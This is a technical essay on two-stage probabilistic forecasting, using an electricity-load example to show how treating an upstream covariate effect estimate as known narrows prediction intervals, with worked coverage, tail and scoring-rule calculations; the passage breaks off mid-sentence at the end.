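# Treating Estimated Covariate Effects as Known in Two-Stage Probabilistic Forecasts

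## How two-stage forecasts work

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a range of possible outcomes, while a point forecast gives a single number. Many probabilistic forecasts depend on covariates, which are measurable conditions, such as temperature, price or a change of policy, that shift the outcome. Forecasters often make these forecasts in two stages. First, an upstream model estimates the covariate effect, which is the change in the outcome per unit of the covariate. The forecasting model then combines that estimate with the covariate's value on the day being forecast to produce a forecast distribution. For example, an electricity company might take an effect of 50 megawatts (MW) per degree Celsius from a study of past summers and use it every morning to forecast the day's load, which is the demand its power stations have to meet.

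The estimate of 50 comes from a limited amount of data, so the true effect could easily be 47 or 54. If the forecaster treats 50 as exact, the calculation leaves out that uncertainty and the forecast range is usually too narrow. How much too narrow depends on how large the uncertainty is compared with everything else that makes the outcome vary.

### Why analysts split the work

In principle, analysts could fit one joint model in which all the data inform all the parameters, and it would carry every uncertainty through automatically. *Better together* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) lists reasons why analysts avoid this. Separate research communities often build the parts of the model. The data behind one part may be confidential, or the joint computation may be too heavy. Sometimes analysts trust one part more than the other and don't want errors in the less trusted part to affect it.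 In drug research, for instance, how the body processes a drug is better understood than the drug's effects, so some analysts first fit a model of the processing by itself, then pass its results to the model of the effects.

In air pollution research, the second team may have little choice but to work in two stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the output of a large spatial pollution model, which universities, agencies and companies use in their own models. Larin and Kowal (2025) explain in *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* that a joint analysis by the usual methods would mean re-fitting the pollution model for every new use. This would take too much computation, and most users have neither the model's input data nor its full specification.

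Convenience is another reason to split the work. Lipman and Rodriguez (2024), in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling*, describe passing point estimates downstream as the most common way to build a data-analysis pipeline. This takes only existing code and a few function calls, and an analyst can swap one part without touching the rest. They say it also understates uncertainty and sometimes introduces bias. Splitting the work doesn't make these problems inevitable, because what gets lost depends on what the upstream team passes on.

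### What passes between the stages

The basic model is linear:

y∗ = a + x∗′β + e

Here y∗ is the outcome to forecast, and the star distinguishes the forecast case from past data. The covariate values, each measured from a reference level, are listed in x∗, and β is the list of their true effects, so x∗′β is the sum of each value times its effect. The constant a is the expected outcome when every covariate is at its reference level. The last term, e, is the outcome noise, which is the variation that would remain if the effects were known exactly. It has mean zero and variance σ². In practice forecasters must also estimate a and σ, but it helps to treat them as known for now.

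The running example is an invented load forecast. Daily load rises by an estimated β̂ = 50 MW per degree, with a standard error of 3.5. The forecast day is x∗ = 8 degrees above the reference temperature, and outcome noise has a standard deviation of σ = 200 MW.

Suppose the upstream team provides only β̂. The forecaster adds 8 × 50 = 400 MW to the reference load and puts noise with a standard deviation of 200 MW around the result. The forecaster cannot tell from the number 50 whether the team estimated it from thirty days of data or thirty years.

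Along with β̂, the team could send its covariance matrix, V, which summarises the effect uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty about the true effect. The diagonal of V holds the squared standard errors (in the example, V is 3.5², or 12.25). With several covariates, the other entries record how the errors in their estimated effects vary together. If hot days are also humid, for example, the upstream model may overestimate the effect of heat on load and underestimate that of humidity, and the two errors partly cancel in the forecast. A forecaster who received only the two standard errors couldn't know that. The forecaster can use β̂ and V to reconstruct an approximate distribution for the effects, usually a normal one.

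The team could instead send draws, a file of perhaps a thousand plausible values of β. A Bayesian upstream model samples them from its posterior distribution, the distribution of the parameters given the data. Other models can produce something similar by re-fitting to resampled data. In the load example, about two thirds of the draws would lie between 46.5 and 53.5 if the distribution is roughly normal. But upstream posteriors can be lopsided or heavy-tailed, or have several peaks, as Larin and Kowal note. Draws preserve those shapes, which a normal approximation built from V would lose.

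### The plug-in forecast and the full predictive distribution

A plug-in forecast is the forecast distribution computed as if β̂ were the true effect. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, note that it is also called "naive" or "estimative". Plugging in an estimate understates uncertainty and makes the result sensitive to the particular estimate used. *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* (2024) lists both drawbacks.

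The full predictive distribution averages over the plausible values of the effect:

p(y∗ | data) = ∫ p(y∗ | β) p(β | data) dβ

One way to forecast is to average the forecast distributions that would hold under each possible β, weighting each by how plausible the data make that β. Tian and colleagues trace this idea to a 1774 memoir by Laplace.

Monte Carlo propagation computes the average by simulation. The forecaster draws a value of β, calculates a + x∗′β, adds one draw of outcome noise, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The pooled results approximate the full predictive distribution, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles bound a 95% interval. If the forecaster omits the noise, which is an easy mistake, the results describe only the *expected* load on such a day.

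For the linear load model, the two forecasts have the same centre, as long as the plausible effects average to β̂, but differ in spread. In other models, the centres can differ too. *Progression to the mean* (2026) makes the same comparison for clinical models that predict a patient's risk. The plug-in prediction uses the most probable value of each coefficient, while the alternative averages the predicted risk over the whole posterior. Because risk is a nonlinear function of the coefficients, averaging can change the predicted risk.

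Effect uncertainty is a form of second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the parameters of a probability distribution rather than the randomness the distribution describes. Uncertainty about σ is another form. The variance ratio r is a convenient measure of how much a plug-in forecast leaves out. It is the forecast variance due to effect uncertainty divided by the variance the plug-in forecast already includes.

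### Judging an interval

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown parameter, while a prediction interval is a range for a future value that is still random at the time of the forecast. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, insists on keeping the terms separate because some textbooks call both confidence intervals. In the load example, a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 43 to 57 MW per degree. A prediction interval for load must account for the noise as well as the uncertainty in this effect.

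Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated nominal level, so 95% intervals should contain about 95 of every 100 loads. Because coverage is an average, it can hide clusters of misses. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) describes nominal 95% intervals that covered only about 66% of outcomes, with the misses concentrated in stretches where the intervals contained almost no outcomes.

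Coverage is one test of calibration, which *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines as statistical consistency between forecast distributions and outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and measuring it doesn't require outcomes. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out that a forecast that puts all its probability on one number is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated.

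Calibration alone isn't enough to judge a forecast. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean was itself drawn from a standard normal. One imaginary forecaster knew the mean each time and issued the right distribution. Another ignored it and always issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both have correct coverage in the long run, but the informed forecaster's 95% intervals extend 1.96 either side of the centre, while the other's extend 2.77. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. A plug-in forecast of load is sharper than the full predictive distribution by construction, but under this rule that is an advantage only if its intervals still have correct coverage.

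Forecasters use proper scoring rules to assess calibration and sharpness in a single number. Under these rules, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. The interval score, for example, adds the width of the interval to a penalty that grows with how far the outcome falls outside it.

### Other reasons a forecast misses

Forecast errors from other sources, such as outcome noise, are easy to blame on uncertainty about the effect. More upstream data reduces the error in β̂ but not the outcome noise. The noise is also drawn anew each day, while the error in β̂ stays the same until someone re-estimates the effect.

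Uncertainty about future covariate values is separate from uncertainty about their effects. The example takes the 8 degrees as given, but a real forecaster would have only a weather forecast, and a one-degree error would change the expected load by 50 MW even if the estimated effect were exactly right. Standard regression intervals omit this uncertainty, so the textbook chapter *Forecasting* advises readers to treat them as conditional on the assumed covariate values. The omission doesn't matter for public holidays and other calendar variables, which *Forecasting with regression* notes are known in advance, or when a planner chooses the value by asking what load would be at 8 degrees above reference. In other cases it can be serious, and Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, argues that overly narrow intervals are a particular problem for models that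 forecast from assumed covariate values.

The form of the model may also be wrong. Load might climb faster at 35 degrees than at 25, or households might buy air conditioners and change the relationship between temperature and load. Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models for predicting the oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals for 1990 contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the overall predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the selected model, which is normally the only part an analyst counts.

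Published lists of the sources of forecast uncertainty differ. Statistician Rob Hyndman's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014) lists the random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past will continue. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) adds choices such as how many past values a model uses. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1999) adds mismeasurement of the economy's starting state. In all three, uncertainty about covariate effects belongs under parameter estimates.

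### Two set-ups that look alike

In the load example, the upstream model supplies a coefficient, and the forecaster uses it directly without fitting a second regression. In much of the literature on two-stage models, the upstream model instead predicts the covariate, and a second model, fitted to outcome data, estimates its own coefficient on that prediction. Larin and Kowal study a case of this kind. Most places have no pollution monitor, so an upstream model predicts each county's exposure to fine particles, and a second model regresses mortality on the predictions.

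The difference matters because re-fitting absorbs some of the upstream error. Counties with badly predicted exposure lie further from the fitted line, and the second model counts that extra scatter as noise. In the simplest case Larin and Kowal analyse, true exposures have variance σ_ζ² and the upstream measurements add independent error with variance σ_u². If θ is the true coefficient, a regression on the predicted exposures finds a noise variance of

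σ² + θ²λσ_u², where λ = σ_ζ² / (σ_ζ² + σ_u²)

and not σ² alone. So even a plug-in analysis ends up with some of the missing uncertainty in its noise term. With direct use of a coefficient there is no second fit to do this, and if the forecaster never receives V, its contribution is gone. (A forecaster who sets σ from the record of past forecast misses is a partial exception, since those misses already include errors in the effect.)

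Running draws of β through the forecasting formula is correct for the load example. But running draws of exposure through the mortality regression, one set at a time, shrinks the estimated coefficient from θ to λθ, because each draw adds scatter unrelated to mortality. If σ_ζ² and σ_u² are equal, the coefficient halves. A joint analysis avoids this by giving more weight to draws that fit the mortality data. Statisticians call a version that blocks this feedback a "cut" analysis. Jacob and colleagues defend cutting in some cases where the second model is suspect and its data might distort sound first-stage estimates.

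### A disagreement about size

Some forecasters think the omission usually matters little. A standard forecasting function in the programming language R leaves the uncertainty of regression coefficients out of its standard errors, and R Documentation's *Forecast from ARIMA fits* cites the econometrician Andrew Harvey for the view that the effect is small. Chatfield mostly agrees, because the effect on coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and uncertainty about the model's structure is likely to matter more. Chatfield makes an exception for series with fewer than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many parameters and the forecast horizon is distant.

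Yet Chatfield also holds that prediction intervals are generally too narrow, and Hyndsight puts the actual coverage of some nominal 95% intervals at between 71% and 87%. Hyndman blames the omitted sources of uncertainty as a group, so we can't tell from the shortfall alone how much of it comes from estimated effects. Both sides are also mainly discussing models fitted to the same series they forecast. In a two-stage forecast, the relevant n is the number of observations behind the upstream estimate, which may be small even when the load record is long. The forecaster multiplies the error in that estimate by x∗, so the resulting error could be "small", as Harvey says, on a mild day but not in a heatwave.

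## Theory for a single forecast

In a linear model with normal errors, all the losses from a plug-in forecast depend on the variance ratio r, which makes it possible to quantify the effect that Harvey and Chatfield call small.

The law of total variance splits the variance of an outcome into two parts. One is the average variance that remains for a given β, and the other is the variance of the expected outcome as β ranges over its plausible values:

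Var(y∗) = E[Var(y∗ | β)] + Var(E[y∗ | β]) = σ² + x∗′Vx∗

The first part is the outcome noise. The second is the effect uncertainty after multiplication by the covariate values, and with a single covariate it is just x∗² times the squared standard error. A plug-in forecast includes only σ², so

r = x∗′Vx∗ / σ²

In the load example, x∗′Vx∗ is 8² × 12.25 = 784 and σ² is 40,000, so r is about 0.02. The error from the estimated effect has a standard deviation of 28 MW, and the noise has a standard deviation of 200 MW. Because the variances add, the total standard deviation is √(28² + 200²), or about 202 MW.

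None of this requires normal distributions, but the next step does. If the error in β̂ and the noise are both normal, the outcome varies around the centre of the forecast with variance σ²(1 + r). A proper 95% interval therefore extends 1.96σ√(1 + r) either side. The plug-in interval extends 1.96σ, which is 1/√(1 + r) of the proper width, and its coverage is

2Φ(1.96/√(1 + r)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table gives the results for several values of r, starting with the load example. Its last two columns concern tails and scores, which come up below.

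| r | Plug-in width, % of proper width | Coverage of nominal 95% interval | Exceedances of the 99.9% upper limit, as a multiple of the stated rate | Expected log-score loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.0 | 94.8% | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 93.8% | 1.6 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 89.4 | 92.0% | 2.9 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 81.6 | 89.0% | 5.8 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 83.4% | 14 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 67.3% | 61 | 0.807 |

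Up to about r = 1, coverage falls by roughly 1.2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in r. At the load forecaster's value of r, this means about one extra miss every 440 days, which nobody would notice. For r to reach 0.25 on the same day, the standard error would have to be 12.5 MW per degree instead of 3.5, about what the upstream team would get from a thirteenth of the data.

The ratio also rises when the noise falls. Suppose the forecaster adds better predictors and halves σ to 100 MW. The error from the temperature effect is still 28 MW, but r quadruples to 0.08. So an omission that was once harmless can start to matter as the forecasting model improves.

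With several covariates, r depends on the combination of their values as well as their size. Suppose the estimated effects of heat and humidity each contribute an error of 28 MW on a hot, humid day, and the two errors have a correlation of −0.8. They mostly cancel, leaving a combined error of 18 MW and an r of 0.008. On an equally hot day when humidity is equally far below its reference level, the same upstream estimates produce errors that reinforce each other. The combined error is then 53 MW and r is 0.07, nine times as large.

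The coverages in the table are averages over many possible upstream studies as well as many days, but a real forecaster has only one estimate. At r = 1, plug-in intervals have 95% coverage if β̂ is exact but only 48% if it is two standard errors off, and the coverage stays the same on every day with the same x∗. Coverage varies less for full predictive intervals, from 99% in the first case to 78% in the second. Their coverage is correct on average over upstream studies, but the forecaster cannot tell from V which case applies.

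### Why tails suffer more

Suppose the company wants a 99.9% upper limit, a load that demand should exceed on one day in 1,000. The plug-in forecast places this limit 3.09σ above the centre. If r is 0.25, the true standard deviation is 1.12σ, so the limit is only 2.76 true standard deviations above the centre. Demand then exceeds it on 2.9 days in 1,000, nearly three times the stated rate. With the same r, demand falls outside the 95% interval on 8 days in 100 instead of 5, a smaller increase of 60%.

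The difference comes from the shape of the normal curve, whose height falls in proportion to exp(−z²/2) at z standard deviations from the centre. Far enough out, widening the distribution multiplies the probability of exceeding a limit by roughly

√(1 + r) × exp( z²r / (2(1 + r)) )

The exponent is proportional to z², so it quadruples when a limit is twice as far from the mean. But the absolute error is largest much closer to the mean. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) compares stated and actual probabilities for a normal distribution estimated from ten values, and finds the largest gaps near the 10% and 90% points. The relative error keeps growing beyond those points.

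Engineers who design for rare events work in this region. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated 5,000 records of 50 annual values from a normal distribution, fitted each by maximum likelihood, and calculated how often new values would exceed the fitted limits. The "100-year" level would be exceeded once every 74 years on average, and the "200-year" level once every 135 years, or 1.48 times as often as stated. They give the example of a government with 1,000 independent flood defences, each designed to have a 1% chance of failing in a year. The government would plan for ten failures a year, but more than ten would occur on average.

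Most of that excess comes from treating the estimated standard deviation as known, and little of it from the uncertain mean. With 50 observations, r is 1/50, or 0.02, as in the load example, and the formula above, which accounts only for the uncertain mean, gives about 1.08 times the stated exceedances of the 200-year level. With the generalised extreme value distribution, a standard model for annual maxima that has a third parameter for the shape of the tail, Jewson and colleagues found 2.24 times the stated exceedances. So a forecaster who needs tail probabilities should consider every estimated parameter that controls the spread, and the covariate effect may not cause the largest error.

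### Why average scores suffer less

The log score is a proper scoring rule equal to the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. When outcomes really have variance σ²(1 + r), a forecast with variance σ² and the same centre has an expected loss, relative to the full predictive distribution, of

½ [ r − ln(1 + r) ] ≈ r²/4 for small r

This loss grows with the square of r, whereas coverage falls in proportion to r. The loss is 0.013 at r = 0.25 and about 0.0001 in the load example.

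The loss is small because the plug-in forecast's overconfidence usually improves its score. At r = 0.25, its density is higher than the full predictive density for any outcome within 1.06σ of the centre, so it scores better on the roughly two outcomes in three that land there. It scores worse on the rest, and much worse on a few, but the gains and losses nearly cancel. The continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome, is even less sensitive, worsening by about 0.3% at r = 0.25.

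This makes the loss hard to detect from forecast scores. The difference in log score between the two forecasts has a day-to-day standard deviation of r/√2. At r = 0.25, a forecaster would need about 700 independent comparisons for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. In the load example, it would take more than 80,000, or over 200 years of daily forecasts. These figures are optimistic because they assume a new upstream estimate for every comparison. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods' tail limits are equally good.

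### Aitchison's result

Kullback–Leibler loss is the expected shortfall in log score compared with a forecaster who knows the true parameters. In *Goodness of prediction fit* (1975), John Aitchison proved two results about this loss, which George, Liang and Xu (2006) restate in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*. First, for any prior over the parameters, the forecast that averages over the posterior has the lowest possible average loss. Second, if the outcome is normal with a known variance and an unknown mean, averaging over the posterior from a flat prior has a lower expected loss than plugging in the maximum likelihood estimate, whatever the true mean is.

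The second result is the stronger one, because it doesn't depend on believing the prior. In the notation used here its proof is short. For a single outcome,

expected loss of the plug-in forecast = r/2

expected loss of the full predictive distribution = ½ ln(1 + r)

and ln(1 + r) is less than r for every positive r. Neither expression contains the true mean, so the ranking can't reverse somewhere in the parameter space.

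Still, at r = 0.25, averaging reduces the loss from not knowing the effect only from 0.125 to 0.112, or about a tenth. The rest remains because the forecast is centred in slightly the wrong place, and widening the distribution doesn't move its centre. Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*, shows that this holds well beyond the normal case. With p parameters and n observations, the leading term of the loss is p/(2n) for both kinds of forecast, and the losses differ only in terms of order 1/n².

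Later work still supports averaging but improves on the flat prior. George and colleagues describe a proof that, with three or more unknown means, averaging with a prior that pulls the means towards a common point beats flat-prior averaging. This parallels Stein's result about estimating several means at once. A forecast is admissible if no other forecast does at least as well for every value of the means and better for some. Brown, George and Xu (2008) show in *Admissible predictive density estimation* that every admissible forecast in this normal problem is an average over some posterior. A plug-in forecast with the maximum likelihood estimate is never admissible.

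Ročková (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression*, calls plugging in a "malpractice" that Aitchison denounced. This is fair as a statement about ranking, but the theorem gives no minimum margin, and a forecaster with r = 0.02 loses very little by plugging in.

### Estimated noise and distant covariate values

So far σ has been a known number, while in practice forecasters estimate it from the scatter of past outcomes. If a single regression supplies both the effect and the noise, there is an exact answer. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, apply it to weather forecasts, where meteorologists correct a weather model's output m by regressing past observations y on it. The usual corrected forecast is a plug-in one, a normal distribution with mean â + b̂m∗ and variance ĉ², where ĉ is the estimated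 noise. The full predictive distribution is

y∗ ~ t with n − 2 degrees of freedom, centre â + b̂m∗ and squared scale ĉ² [ 1 + 1/n + (m∗ − m̄)² / Σ(m_t − m̄)² ]

In the square brackets, the 1 is the contribution from the noise, 1/n is from uncertainty about the level of the line, and the last term is from uncertainty about its slope. The last two terms sum to r. Uncertainty about ĉ instead changes the shape of the forecast distribution from normal to Student's t. The t distribution has heavier tails because it is an average of normal distributions of different widths, and the wide ones contribute most of the density far from the centre.

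Siegert and colleagues illustrate this with n = 20 and a forecast one standard deviation from the mean of the past data, which they consider typical for climate forecasts. The squared scale rises by 10% and the t distribution has 18 degrees of freedom. The two curves are close on a graph, and they warn readers not to expect substantial differences in forecast quality. A nominal 95% plug-in interval contains about 92% of outcomes here. Uncertainty about the line alone would lower coverage to 93.8%, so more than half of the shortfall comes from estimating the noise.

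In a two-stage forecast, σ can be estimated from far more data than β. The load forecaster might estimate σ from ten years of daily records, which makes the t distribution practically normal, while β̂ comes from a much smaller upstream study. The exact formula no longer applies because the two estimates come from different data, but Monte Carlo propagation needs only one extra step, drawing a value of σ along with each value of β.

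The slope term explains why r grows as x∗ leaves the range of the upstream data. A regression line passes through the mean of its data, and an error in the slope tilts it around that point, so the further away the forecast, the larger the error. EViews' *Forecast Basics*, the manual page of a widely used econometrics program, gives its users the same warning about covariates far from their means. If d is the distance from the mean in standard deviations of the past covariate values, then for a single covariate

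r = (1 + d²)/n

With 20 observations, r is 0.05 at the mean, 0.25 at two standard deviations from it and 0.5 at three. By the table above, coverage at three standard deviations is about 89% even if σ is known.

Forecasts from a time trend are always at the edge of the data. The next point after a long, evenly spaced record has d² of about 3, so r is about 4/n, four times its value in the middle of the record. Jewson and colleagues give the matching t formula for weather extremes with a trend. In that field the covariate is often global mean temperature, and analysts usually want the risk in today's climate, where that temperature is near the top of its historical range. Each added covariate adds a coefficient to estimate, and the *Reference Charts* confirm by simulation that the underestimation of tail risk grows with the number of covariates.

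An extrapolated forecast can miss by more than r implies, because the formula includes the error in the estimated slope but not the error from assuming that the relationship stays linear beyond the observed data.

### When the covariate is also a forecast

Now replace the known 8 degrees with a weather forecast that has mean μ and variance s², with errors independent of the error in β̂. The variance of the product of temperature and its effect is then

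Var(xβ) = β̂²s² + μ²V + s²V

Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, worked out formulae of this kind for regression equations and whole systems of equations. The first term is the weather uncertainty passed through the estimated effect, and a careful plug-in forecaster already includes it by simulating temperatures. The other two terms exist only because β is uncertain. The variance ratio becomes

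r = (μ² + s²)V / (σ² + β̂²s²)

If the weather forecast has a standard error of 1 degree, the numerator rises from 784 to 796 and the denominator from 40,000 to 42,500, so r falls from 0.0196 to 0.0187. With a standard error of 3 degrees, r falls to 0.0143.

An uncertain covariate can raise or lower r. The new ratio lies between the old one and V/β̂², the squared relative standard error of the effect. In the load example, V/β̂² is (3.5/50)², or about 0.005, and r falls towards it. If the upstream team's standard error were half the size of the effect, V/β̂² would be 0.25, and an uncertain covariate would raise any r below that.

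A lower r doesn't mean a better forecast, either. Effect uncertainty is now a smaller share of the total, but the total standard deviation has risen to 208 MW. Ignoring the weather error would leave out more than three times as much variance as ignoring the effect error (2,500 against 784), so for this company, propagating the uncertainty in the temperature forecast should take priority over propagating the uncertainty in β.

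The product of two normal variables isn't normal, so the forecast error isn't normal even when the covariate forecasts are, as *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (1996) points out. In the load example, the s²V term responsible for this contributes only 12 to a total variance of about 43,300, so the coverage formula remains an excellent approximation. The approximation would be poor if both the covariate and its effect were very uncertain.

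### Beyond the normal linear model

For other models there is usually no exact formula, but the size of the error follows the same pattern. Under standard smoothness conditions, plug-in coverage errors shrink at the 1/n rate that Chatfield mentions, a result that Tian and colleagues trace to Cox (1975) and later work. Tian and colleagues outline the argument for an upper limit. Let κ(θ̂) be the true probability that the outcome falls below the limit computed from the estimate θ̂. If the estimate were exact, κ would equal the nominal level. Expanding around the true value θ and averaging over possible estimates gives

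coverage = nominal level + κ′(θ) × (bias of θ̂) + ½ κ″(θ) × (variance of θ̂) + smaller terms

Estimates that are too high and too low cancel in the first-derivative term, apart from any bias. They don't cancel in the second-derivative term, because a limit that is too low by some amount usually adds more misses than a limit too high by the same amount prevents. Both the bias and the variance shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the coverage error does too. (A bootstrap correction can reduce it to order 1/n².)

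The simplest case is a future value from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) gives the plug-in variance as 1 and the averaged variance as 1 + 1/(n − 1) with n − 1 past values. The paper is about detecting a change in the process that generates the data, a setting where collecting more data does not always help. Older observations reduce the apparent uncertainty, but those from before the change also pull the estimate towards a mean that no longer applies.

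The order of an error does not determine its size at a given n. *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) isolates the size of this error in insurers' forecasts of unpaid claims, which use small tables of past payments. Simulated intervals computed with the true parameters covered between 94.7% and 95.7% of outcomes at every table size. Substituting estimates reduced coverage by 13.7 percentage points with the least data and by 2.1 points with the most. The paper concludes that the plug-in method is unusable for tables with 7 rows and essentially calibrated once they have 20 to 30. In the normal model, a loss of 13.7 points would require an r of more than 1.

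Averaging over the parameters doesn't guarantee correct coverage either. The coverage of a posterior predictive distribution generally also has an error of order 1/n, whose size depends on the prior (Sweeting and Jewson, 2026). For some models, a particular prior removes this error. In normal regression, a flat prior on the coefficients combined with a prior proportional to 1/σ gives the t distribution above, whose coverage is exact. For many other models, the prior that gives correct coverage at the 95% level is wrong at the 99% level. In *The predictive discrepancy*, Sweeting and Jewson therefore look for the prior that minimises the coverage error across all levels together. In models with several parameters, this prior often has to depend on the data. So the advantage of averaging in small samples comes partly from using a sensible prior.

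McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that the plug-in forecast and the full predictive distribution converge as data accumulate, so the choice between them stops mattering in large samples. They measure the distance between the two by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Their main condition is that the posterior concentrates around a single parameter value. The model needn't be correct, so both forecasts can converge on the same wrong answer. They present the result as formal support for the folklore that parameter uncertainty matters little "relative to data and model uncertainty".

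This result has two limitations for a two-stage forecaster. First, the theorem describes what happens as n grows, but the upstream study's sample may never get larger. Second, total variation measures absolute differences in probability, so large relative errors in the tails barely affect it. At r = 0.25, the plug-in and full distributions differ by at most 5.4 percentage points on the probability of any event, yet demand exceeds the plug-in 99.9% limit almost three times as often as it should.

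McLatchie and colleagues warn against reading their result as a recommendation to use the plug-in forecast. They give the example of a yes-or-no event that happens more often than not. In a small sample, every observation can still be a failure. With a true success rate of 60% and five observations, the chance of this is about 1%. The plug-in forecast would then assign zero probability to any future success, which is the worst possible forecast, and any averaging would have improved it. In their simulations of this model, the amount of averaging still affected accuracy in some samples of 100.

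For a single yes-or-no event, plugging in the posterior mean of the success rate gives the same forecast as averaging over the posterior, so ignoring effect uncertainty does no harm. But for two or more events forecast jointly, *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that averaging does better under every strictly proper scoring rule. In its example, after five observations, the plug-in probability of two failures in a row is 34.0% and the averaged probability is 37.5%. The two events share the same unknown success rate, so a rate lower than estimated makes both failures more likely, and the harm from ignoring this grows with the number of events in the forecast.

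## Theory for totals, long horizons and rates

A forecast of total load resembles a forecast of several failures in a row, because every day shares the same unknown effect. Suppose the electricity company is buying fuel for the next 30 days, all of them 8 degrees above the reference temperature. The noise raises load on some days and lowers it on others, so much of it cancels in the total, but the error in β̂ does not. If the true effect is 53.5 MW per degree instead of the estimated 50, the forecast is 28 MW too low on all 30 days.

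For a sum of m outcomes with the same covariate values and independent noise,

Var(total) = mσ² + m²x∗′Vx∗

The second term contains m² because the same error is added m times and the sum is then squared. Dividing this term by the first gives m × x∗′Vx∗ / σ², so r for the total is m times r for a single day. The monthly average has the same r as the monthly total, since dividing by 30 shrinks both kinds of error equally.

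| Days in the total | SD from noise (MW-days) | SD from the effect (MW-days) | r | Coverage of nominal 95% plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 28 | 0.02 | 94.8% |
| 7 | 529 | 196 | 0.14 | 93.4% |
| 30 | 1,095 | 840 | 0.59 | 88.0% |
| 90 | 1,897 | 2,520 | 1.76 | 76.2% |

At about 51 days, the effect contributes as much variance as the noise. The upstream estimate is equally good in every row, so a forecaster who checked only the daily intervals would not see the problem with the quarterly ones.

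If the temperature varies, the error in the total from β̂ depends on the sum of the covariate values. In a month with 15 days at 8 degrees above the reference temperature and 15 days at 8 degrees below, the daily errors from β̂ cancel. But the company also has to estimate a, the load at the reference temperature, and an error in a recurs every day whatever the weather.

In a Monte Carlo simulation of the total, the forecaster has to draw β once per simulated month and use it for all 30 days. Drawing a new β every day turns the upstream error into extra daily noise, which averages out. The resulting 30-day interval would cover 88.4% of totals, hardly better than the plug-in interval's 88.0%.

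### When the noise persists

Daily noise is rarely independent, since whatever raised load unexpectedly today may still be there tomorrow. Suppose the noise on two days k days apart has correlation ρᵏ. The noise variance of a long m-day total is then about mσ²(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, this is three times the variance under independence, so r grows only a third as fast. For the 30-day total, r is 0.21 and plug-in coverage is 92.6%, compared with 88.0% when the noise is independent.

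These figures assume that the forecaster allows for the autocorrelation. A forecaster who propagates the effect uncertainty but treats the noise as independent gets 82% coverage for the same total, and one who ignores both gets 71%. In this example, allowing for the autocorrelation matters more than propagating the uncertainty in β. Persistent noise in the upstream data can also make the reported V too small, if the upstream team calculated its standard errors as though the observations were independent.

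### Trends

An error in an estimated trend accumulates in the same way. The simplest model is a random walk with drift,

y_t = y_{t−1} + c + e_t

in which each step adds a constant drift c and new independent noise. If the forecaster estimates c as the average of n past changes, the estimate has variance σ²/n. A forecast h steps ahead adds the estimated drift h times, so

forecast error variance = σ²(h + h²/n), and r = h/n

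Coverage therefore depends on the forecast horizon relative to the length of the record. When the two are equal, r is 1 and plug-in coverage is 83%, whether the record has 10 changes or 1,000.

Standard software functions can differ in whether they include uncertainty about the drift. Hyndsight gives an example with two functions from the same R package, one that includes it and one that ignores it, using 50 simulated observations and forecasts up to 40 steps ahead. By the formula, their intervals differ in width by only 1% at the first step. At step 40, r is 40/49, or 0.82, and the plug-in interval is 74% as wide as the proper one.

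Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied this model to the log costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly estimated the drift from only five past changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, so r reached 4. The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to h + h²/n, but it was about twice as large as independent noise would give, and they needed positive autocorrelation to match it.

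In their model, autocorrelation leaves r close to h/n. It increases the accumulated noise and the uncertainty in the estimated drift by about the same factor, because both come from the same series. In the load example, however, V came from a separate study, so persistent noise during the forecast period raised only the denominator of r.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast solar module prices from 33 past changes. They estimated a probability of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Treating the estimated drift as exact, with their parameter values, would have given a probability of about 2%.

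A covariate can take the place of time. An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the cumulative number of units produced, with each doubling of production lowering the cost by a constant percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, regress yearly changes in log cost on yearly changes in log cumulative production, X. For a given path of future production, their error formula implies

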